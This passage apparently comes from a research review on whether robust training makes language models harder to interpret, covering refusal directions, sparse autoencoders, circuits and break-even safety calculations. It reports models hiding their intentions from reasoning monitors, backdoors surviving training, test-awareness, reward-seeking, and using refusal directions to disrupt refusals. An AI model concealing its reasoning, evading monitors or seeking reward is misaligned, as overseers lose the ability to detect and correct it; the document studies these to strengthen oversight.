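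They explained the classifiers' decisions with LIME, a method that removes words from a text at random, records how the classifier's confidence changes, and fits a simple linear model that gives each word a weight. To test an explanation, they deleted the ten highest-ranked words one after another and averaged the loss of confidence:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x_{(k)})\big], \qquad K=10$$

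$f$ is the confidence in the chosen label, and $x_{(k)}$ is the text without its $k$ most important words. The table gives the scores, apparently in percentage points, averaged over 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Model and training | IMDB films | Rotten Tomatoes films | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, adversarial | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
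| RoBERTa, adversarial | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

Adversarial training did better in all six comparisons, but only BERT's gain on IMDB is large. With a second attack, which took its substitutes from a language model instead of a list of synonyms, BERT's score rose on IMDB and fell on the other two datasets. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times but don't report how much these scores varied between runs.

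One result for ordinary data augmentation raises doubts about the measure. Training BERT on reviews translated into German and back lowered its score on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset from 33.43 to 0.39 but barely changed its accuracy. Either the 0.39 is a mistake, or the score can fall this far for reasons unrelated to how well the classifier works.

### Why the deletion scores mislead

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, followed up on the claim using 32 adversarially trained classifiers, one for each combination of two models, four datasets and four attacks. They masked words from most to least important until the classifier changed its answer. The score was the average percentage of words still unmasked at that point, so a classifier that changed its answer with 30% of the words masked, on average, would score 70.

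They concluded that adversarial training had no consistent effect on the score, but their results differ systematically by dataset. On film reviews and on tweets about climate change, the score for unaltered texts rose or fell by less than 4 points. On two collections of online comments labelled for toxicity, it rose by 11 to 82 points in all 16 cases.

Those large rises may not be improvements. About 91% of the comments in one of the collections are inoffensive, and masking words in an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic. Before adversarial training, the RoBERTa classifier kept its answer on 86% of these comments however many words the researchers masked. This is mostly sensible, but it lowers the score. A higher score after adversarial training could mean that the classifier now more easily mislabels comments with missing words.

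*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that scores like Yoo and Qi's also depend on how many words a model uses. Suppose one model adds up four words with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Even if the explanations list these weights exactly, deleting the words from largest weight to smallest lowers the output by an average of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher because it relies mainly on one word.

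The highest possible score differs between real models too. On the same short reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that the model could reach on that text. This changed which models seemed most faithful, but the ranking of explanation methods within each model stayed much the same. They didn't test adversarially trained models, so Yoo and Qi's BERT may merely have come to rely on fewer words. An analyst would then have fewer words to check, but the explanations wouldn't be more accurate.

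Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, tested whether a classifier makes the same prediction for the same reasons after a synonym swap. In their example, a classifier correctly labels both versions of a film review positive, but relies on "clever" in the original and on "cinema" in the altered version. They ranked the words in each version by importance and measured how well the two rankings agreed, using four kinds of network, four datasets and two attacks.

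In Chen and Ji's 32 comparisons, adversarial training improved agreement between the rankings in 14, worsened it in 12 and left it unchanged in 6. For BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, agreement fell in 9 of 16 comparisons and rose in 4. On news articles, for example, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one attack from 12% to 31%, but agreement fell from 0.39 to 0.25. Part of the fall may come from the test, because an attack may have to alter a text more heavily to fool a more robust classifier. Agreement improved when Chen and Ji added a penalty for giving a word and its substitute different importance, so models may need to be trained specifically to produce stable explanations.

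### Estimating a refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct before-and-after comparison for chat models. It compares three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The first had only its developer's ordinary safety fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of how to respond to dangerous requests. The second was trained further with perturbed embeddings, and the third with perturbed activations in the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

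Abbas and colleagues built on a finding by Arditi et al. (2024) that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To estimate it, they gave the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h(\text{harmful}_i) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h(\text{harmless}_i)$$

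If a neuron's average activation is 0.8 on the harmful instructions and 0.2 on the harmless ones, its entry in $r$ is 0.6. A neuron with the same average activation on both sets has an entry of zero.

The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets, not just the decision to refuse. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so they also differed in topic and phrasing. For example, the harmful set included a request for a script to exploit software, while the harmless set included a request for health tips. A neuron that responds to computing terms could therefore contribute to the "refusal" direction.

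*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 entries to break down one such direction, which separated a small model's refusals from its wrong answers. Most of the entries involved concerned tone, such as hedging, politeness, official language and apology. Only one produced the opening word of the refusal, and that word accounted for the causal effect. Someone who interpreted the whole direction as the model's decision to refuse would therefore be interpreting mostly tone.

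The direction may also depend on the kind of request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of prompts and compares the directions using sparse autoencoder features. The study treats a change in behaviour after steering as evidence that a direction is relevant, which is weaker than showing that refusals depend on it. Neither 2026 study compares a model before and after robust training.

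### A more compact representation of refusal

Abbas and colleagues then asked how many directions the differences between harmful and harmless instructions occupied. They paired the instructions and subtracted the activations within each pair, which gives a matrix with one row per pair. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for as much of this matrix as possible, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. If $\sigma_i$ is the strength of direction $i$, its share is

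$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first direction lies along the first axis and accounts for 18 of the 20 units of squared length, or 90%. The second accounts for the remaining 10%.

The table gives the shares for the three versions of Llama 2.

| Training | First direction (%) | Second direction (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
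| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 49.4 | 4.8 | 54.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 48.6 |
| Perturbed activations | 54 | 20 | 74 |

Latent adversarial training made the model's representation of refusal more compact, while perturbing the embeddings made it slightly less compact. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions. The embedding-trained model is a fairer baseline for latent adversarial training than the original model, which had no further training.

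Most of the increase came from the second direction. In the original model, the first direction's share was about ten times the second's, but after latent adversarial training it was less than three times as large. Two directions together therefore describe the difference better than before, but using only the first leaves out a second direction that is more important than it was in the original model. The study doesn't establish what the second direction represents.

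The shares also depend on whether Abbas and colleagues subtracted the average difference before the decomposition, which the paper doesn't specify. In the small example, subtracting the average difference, (3, 0), would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the second axis would account for everything. If they did subtract it, the shares describe how the pairs differ from each other after the refusal direction itself is removed.

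If the result holds, an analyst could track most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests with two numbers per input, but the same compactness would give an attacker a clearer target. When the researchers used the estimated directions to disrupt refusal, all three versions of the model refused only a minority of harmful requests, and the direction from the latent-trained version disrupted refusal most in all three. The evidence is weaker that latent training made the model more vulnerable to its own direction than the original was to its own, because the confidence intervals overlap.

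### GPT-2 Small before and after adversarial training

Elimadi's study of GPT-2 Small gives more detail about a model's internal computation, but the model has only 124 million parameters and isn't trained to refuse requests. Elimadi continued training one ordinary and six adversarial versions from the same starting weights, on the same billion tokens in the same order. The adversarial versions trained on a mix of clean text and text with perturbed embeddings.

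The main comparison used the most robust version that passed Elimadi's checks. Attacks raised its prediction loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary version. Both versions were more than 99% accurate on the earlier task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which makes it possible to compare how they do it.

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders with 12,288 entries on one layer of each model. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, or about 12% lower when each token's activations were scaled to the same length. In the name task, 1,196 entries were active at the important positions in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the other model. The number of entries that accounted for 90% of the estimated influence on the answer was also lower in the robust model, at 276 compared with 343. The differences were in the same direction when Elimadi retrained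 the autoencoders from other random starts.

This resembles the result in Elimadi's toy models, where adversarial training made networks drop features. But the GPT-2 autoencoders used nearly all their entries somewhere in the text, so the robust model's use of fewer entries on one task doesn't show that it represents fewer features overall.

The study also looked for circuits, which are sets of connections that can reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the network. Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections between attention heads and MLP layers by their estimated effect. The top $k$ kept their normal values, and the others took values from a prompt with the two names swapped. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the correct name, the recovered share of the behaviour is

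$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{normal})-Y(\text{swapped})}$$

The table shows the smallest number of connections tested that reached each level.

| Share of behaviour recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training would leave an analyst with far fewer connections to study for a nearly complete account, but would not help with a rough one. All six adversarially trained versions needed fewer connections than the ordinary one at 90% and 95%, as did a robust model trained on a different text collection.

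The size of the advantage is less certain. The robust model recovered 97% of the behaviour with 2,000 connections, 92% with 4,000 and more than 95% with 8,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as connections are added, the advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The gap at 90% also depends on the exact threshold, because the ordinary model had already recovered 89% with 2,000 connections. Elimadi used 200 prompts and didn't measure how much circuit size varies between ordinary training runs. Even 2,000 connections are too many for a person to inspect one by one, so finding a smaller circuit doesn't necessarily mean understanding it.

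On a second task, where the model should predict a year later than the one in the prompt, robustness training lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.44. The name task had shown no such drop. The robust model used fewer autoencoder entries on this task too, but this could simply reflect its weaker performance.

### Whether tools still work after robust training

Developers often retrain models, so it matters whether a probe, direction or autoencoder fitted to one version still works on the next. The Llama 2 study provides some evidence that directions do. Directions estimated from the original and from the latent-trained version affected refusal in all three versions, so robust training hadn't changed the representation enough to make them ineffective. However, all three versions came from the same original weights, and two models trained separately would probably have less in common.

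Refitting a tool to a new model doesn't always improve the tool. The directions estimated from the other two versions affected the embedding-trained version's refusals more than its own direction did. Its own direction may have been a poor estimate, perhaps because 100 pairs were too few or because the two sets of instructions differed in irrelevant ways. If so, a model can look resistant to an intervention only because the analyst hasn't found the right direction.

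A probe trained on the original model to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones might misclassify more of them after latent adversarial training. Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations for both kinds of instruction along their two main directions of variation in four layers, and the two groups overlapped more after the training. But a probe can use every direction in a layer, and the groups could still be cleanly separated along directions the plots don't show. The researchers didn't train probes to check.

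Elimadi's study does not settle the question for sparse autoencoders because it used separate autoencoders for the ordinary and robust models. Entry 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to entry 500 in the other, so the study can compare how many entries each model uses but cannot show whether the robust model kept the same features. Elimadi also cites evidence that small changes to a text can alter an autoencoder's description of it while barely changing the language model's activations, so an autoencoder's descriptions could be fragile even when the model is robust.

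There is very little evidence on language models. Elimadi, writing in September 2026, knew of no earlier study that compared the autoencoder features and circuits of matched ordinary and robust language models. The two before-and-after comparisons described here used different tools to study different behaviours in one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 124 million, both several generations old.

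Testing transfer would require little beyond the models Elimadi has already trained. One could apply the ordinary model's autoencoder to the robust model without refitting it, then check whether each entry still responds to the same kinds of text and whether changing it still affects the output in the same way. The test would also need a second ordinary model for comparison, trained on the same amount of different text, because any further training might shift the features enough to make an old autoencoder less accurate.

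## What a tradeoff would mean for safety strategies

Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on both robust training and interpretability. Robust training should make dangerous failures rarer, and inspecting the model's internals should catch those that remain. If robust training made a model harder to inspect, it would strengthen one safeguard while weakening the other, and the model might end up no safer than before.

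### Why a clean test record isn't enough

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) includes a calculation of how much a clean test record can guarantee. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability $p$ on every input, and every value of $p$ is equally likely beforehand. After $n$ acceptable results in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable result in $m$ later uses is

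$$1-\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{n}\,p^{m}\,dp = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million acceptable results, the chance of at least one unacceptable result is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. Hubinger considers the starting assumption conservative. But the calculation also assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in training, which may be far too optimistic.

Hubinger builds on Paul Christiano's proposal for adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. Honest mistakes count as acceptable.

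The adversary can't construct every dangerous input, though. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but the adversary has no way to produce them. Christiano therefore suggested relaxing the adversary's task, so that it only has to describe a dangerous input. Hubinger approximates the risk as

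$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is a description such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". If such an input has a 1% chance of turning up, and the model would misbehave on 90% of such inputs, the estimated risk is 0.9%.

Nobody can measure the second probability by running the model, because nobody can make the input. An overseer has to estimate it by examining the model's internals, which is why Hubinger calls transparency the core problem. This proposal therefore relies on interpretability during robust training. If each round of training made the model harder to interpret, the estimates guiding the next round would get worse.

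A simpler strategy is to finish robust training first and inspect the model afterwards. This assumes that the two safeguards miss different failures and that neither makes the other less effective. Dung and Mai (2025) stress the first assumption in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, arguing that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they don't all fail under the same conditions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that even a layer that misses many things adds value if its errors are "de-correlated" from those of the others (quoted in James Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

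The second assumption isn't safe in general. Adversarial training made image classifiers' gradients more faithful and one chat model's representation of refusal more compact, but it also increased the number of effective features in networks with spare capacity. Robust training could therefore make some models harder to interpret, and the practical question is how much harder they would have to be to cancel its benefit.

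### The break-even point

Suppose a model would fail in 2% of cases and inspection catches 90% of the failures. Undetected failures then occur in 0.2% of cases. If robust training halves the failure rate to 1%, it reduces undetected failures only if inspection still catches more than 80% of failures, because 20% of 1% is also 0.2%.

In general, if $f$ is the failure rate and $c$ the share that inspection catches, with primes for the values after robust training, the developer gains when

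$$f'(1-c') < f(1-c)$$

If failures fall by some factor, the share that inspection misses can therefore grow by up to the same factor without leaving the developer worse off. The table gives the lowest catch rate that meets this condition.

| Catch rate before | Failures halved | Failures cut to a quarter | Failures cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
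| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer whose inspection catches nearly every failure can accept only a small loss of interpretability in exchange for robustness. If inspection catches only half of the failures, robustness training that halves the number of failures is worthwhile even if it makes the model impossible to interpret.

These figures assume that all failures are equally visible. Suppose instead that 10,000 cases include 200 failures, and that inspection catches all of the 160 obvious ones but only half of the 40 hidden ones. The table compares three ways robust training could remove 100 of the 200 failures without changing how readable the model is.

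| Effect of training | Obvious failures | Hidden failures | Share caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 160 | 40 | 90% | 20 |
| Removes only obvious failures | 60 | 40 | 80% | 20 |
| Halves both kinds | 80 | 20 | 90% | 10 |
| Removes all hidden failures first | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

If training removes only the obvious failures, it achieves nothing, because inspection would have caught them anyway. The share of remaining failures that inspection catches also falls to 80%, so a developer might wrongly conclude that training had made the model harder to interpret. Comparing the same failures before and after training avoids that mistake.

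Estimating the terms of the calculation gets harder as failures get rarer. If 300,000 tests turn up no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses cases in which a search is unlikely to find even one catastrophic input. It treats the search as a random process $D$ that produces inputs, and the goal is to estimate the probability $P_D(C(M(x)))$ that the model's output $M(x)$ is catastrophic. This probability can be above zero even if no one ever finds an example. A developer who has found no real failures has to measure the catch rate on planted ones.

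### Failures that survive training

There is some reason to expect that the failures that survive robustness training will be hidden ones. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial training can teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

Later work found that models can also learn to evade a monitor. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a review of papers from March 2025, covers an experiment that penalised models when a monitor flagged their written reasoning. The models often learned to write reasoning that concealed their intentions. A model avoids such a penalty whether it gives up the behaviour or only stops writing about it. A 2026 edition, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, reports that even training on texts that describe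 monitors or the design of safety tests can lead models to evade monitors and score as safer on benchmarks.

Ordinary adversarial training rewards correct outputs under attack. A backdoor can survive this training because the attacks don't reproduce its trigger, but the loss doesn't include the results of any inspection, so the model isn't directly rewarded for hiding the backdoor from someone who examines its activations. Training against a monitor does reward the model for hiding from that monitor. The evidence of concealed reasoning is therefore a reason against putting inspection tools into the training loss, and a much weaker reason against robust training.

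Anthropic's published tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from 2025, show how internal inspection can add to behavioural tests. Henry summarises the results. The model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but its outputs mentioned suspecting a test in more than 80 of them. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. They derived one from the difference between activations when the model was told that a scenario was fictional and when it was told that the scenario was real. When they steered the activations away from such directions, the outputs mentioned tests less often and misaligned actions became more frequent, with rates of 0 to 5% in most settings and 8 or 9% at worst. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

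The internal evidence mattered because the tests alone had suggested a rate of zero. It doesn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mainly reminded the model of its principles, and the previous model had misbehaved about 11% of the time without any steering. The experiment also didn't compare models with and without robust training, but it does show why a developer would want inspection to keep working after training has removed the visible failures.

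### Robust training as an interpretability tool

One response to a possible tradeoff is to choose robust training partly because it can make networks easier to interpret. This argument rests on Ilyas and colleagues' claim that if a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. On this view, interpretability research that doesn't change how networks are trained may be studying networks that have no faithful explanation people can understand.

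The best evidence that robustness can help interpretability comes from image classifiers, where adversarial training produced more faithful gradients and clearer feature visualisations. Interpretability sometimes helps robustness too. Xing and colleagues' agents became more resistant to attack when they were trained to have clear gradient maps. Attacks can also be informative. If adding a recognisable object to a photograph reliably changes its label, an analyst learns something about what the network uses and can test it on new photographs.

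Weak adversarial training barely reduces accuracy, but Kim and colleagues' larger gains in faithfulness came with stronger attacks, which reduced accuracy more. Adversarial training can also require much more computation. Each step of the attack takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training update, so an update with a ten-step attack takes about 11 times as much. Using such attacks only in the last 5% of updates would increase total computation by about half over ordinary training, although a short final stage might not change the representations as much.

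A developer could save money by training a small robust copy and studying it instead of the deployed network. But the explanation would describe the copy, which could differ from the deployed network in its outputs as well as its gradients.

This policy is harder to defend for language models, because the direct comparisons cover only two older models. Any robust network may also be easier to interpret only because it has dropped features that an engineer would want it to keep. The policy makes most sense where developers can measure the gain in faithfulness and accept the loss of accuracy, as they might with a classifier for a narrow task.

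### Keeping inspection separate from training

A different policy allows robust training but keeps inspection tools out of the loss. The developer inspects the model before and after training and releases it only if the tools still work well enough. The main advantage is that training never rewards the model for passing inspection, so a clean result is stronger evidence that the model is harmless.

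In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI compared the risks of relying on helper systems. It subjectively rated the main system's incentive to exploit a reward model as high, and its incentive to exploit an auditing tool as medium. It rated the overall risk as high for reward models and low to medium for auditing tools. Using an auditing tool to compute the training reward would presumably bring its risk closer to that of a reward model. Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training has this risk because the overseer's judgement determines the penalty, so it needs tools that withstand attempts to deceive them.

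Inspecting a model before and after training is less simple than it sounds, because a probe can go out of date. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula that makes the problem precise. They studied reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If $s$ is the score of a trait in one output, such as flattery, and $\omega$ is the factor by which training changes that output's probability, the change in the average score is

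$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term measures the change in how often the model produces outputs with the trait. The second measures the change in the score of the same output. This second term is zero if a person scores the text, but it may not be zero if a probe scores the model's activations, because training can rotate the direction that represents the trait.

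For example, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a probe scores these 1 and the others 0. Training raises the share of flattering answers to 60%, so $\omega$ is 1.2 for them and 0.8 for the rest, and the first term is 0.1. If the representation also rotates so that the probe scores flattering answers only 0.7, the second term is $0.5\times 1.2\times(-0.3) = -0.18$. The average score falls from 0.50 to 0.42 even though flattery has become more common.

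Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of internal traits by training only the layers after the one they measured. A developer who retrains the whole model could use both the old probe and one refitted to the retrained model. If only the old probe misses a flaw that still affects the outputs, the representation has probably moved. If the refitted probe misses it too, the flaw may have become harder to read, or the developer may have refitted the probe badly.

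To turn this into a release criterion, the developer could plant the same flaws at the same strength in both versions and record how many the analysts find in each. The March 2025 review describes a precedent, a game in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. The most effective tools included sparse autoencoders, analysis of the training data, and writing the beginning of the model's reply for it.

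The break-even calculation can supply a minimum score for the test. If inspection used to catch 90% of the flaws and training halves the failures, the minimum is 80%. The test would have to be fairly large to show that a model meets it. Finding 85 of 100 planted flaws is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 77% to 91%, so the true rate could still be below the minimum. Finding 340 of 400 would narrow the range to about 81% to 88%. With either result, accidental flaws could still be harder to find than planted ones.

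Repeated use also weakens the criterion. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the first one that passes, the process favours versions with flaws the tools miss, even though no version was trained on the tools' results. Keeping some tools and planted flaws in reserve for a final check would reduce this effect. The developer should also investigate why a version fails, rather than retrain until the warning disappears.

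*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, similarly recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning, because this ability may be fragile. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended, which would include evidence from activations. Neither document establishes how much monitorability is enough for release.

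For large language models, this second policy currently has the stronger case. It doesn't assume that robust training makes a model more or less readable, so it can be useful while the evidence is this thin. Its weakness is that it offers no remedy. A developer whose model fails the check may have to change the training without knowing which part of it made the model less readable.

### Inspection in current practice

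Interpretability tools already help monitor deployed models, but only as a supplement. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes monitors Anthropic runs in production that use tools to translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such tools have also contributed to audits before release. According to the 2026 review of papers, one showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

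While inspection is unreliable, a modest loss of interpretability matters less. If a model fails in 2% of cases and inspection catches 30% of those failures, failures go undetected in 1.4% of cases. If robust training halved the failure rate, that figure would fall to 1% or less, even if inspection then caught nothing. A developer in this position has little reason to give up effective robust training to protect its inspection tools.

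That could change as other safeguards weaken. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model fails in 2% of cases, a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80% of the failures, and internal inspection catches half of the rest. Undetected failures then occur in 0.2% of cases. If the monitor caught only 40% of failures, inspection would have to catch 83% of the rest to keep that rate at 0.2%. Halving the model's failures would then be worthwhile only if inspection still caught more than 67% of what the monitor missed.

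Researchers are also changing how they judge their tools, which would help with such calculations. Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress. The break-even calculation needs a catch rate measured on a realistic task, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error can't be converted into one.

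### What a model learns and how readable it is

Varied training could make a model less safe without making it harder to interpret. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a model receives 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 updates in which to develop, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 1,000.

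Soubki and colleagues observed a trait spreading in this way. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half of the time later followed almost every wrong one, because following the suggestion had earned rewards on many different questions.

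The evidence on reward-seeking itself is mixed. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader rewarded something other than what their users or developers wanted. Later versions sided more with the grader. The blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find it. One small replication can't rule out the effect in other models, but reward-seeking evidently doesn't grow in every training run. Variety can also spread good traits. The 2026 review reports that alignment training generalised better when it explained the reasons for good behaviour and did so in diverse contexts.

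These findings concern what a model learns, whereas Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis predicts that varied training makes features easier to interpret. Both predictions could be right. A model that seeks reward everywhere might represent what the grader rewards along one direction that is active in every environment, and an analyst could find that direction more easily than ten separate tricks. In that case, robust training would have made the model's motives worse but its representations clearer. A model could also learn to ignore the disguise on a harmful request, as intended, but represent harm in a way that existing probes miss.

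To distinguish a change in reward-seeking from a loss of readability, researchers could train one version of a model in few environments and another in many, then measure how often each seeks reward. Separately, they would plant an identical reward-seeking habit in both versions, check that it affects behaviour equally often, and give the models to analysts who don't know which is which. If the analysts found the planted habit less often in the version trained in more environments, that would be evidence of a loss of readability, whatever the training had done to reward-seeking.
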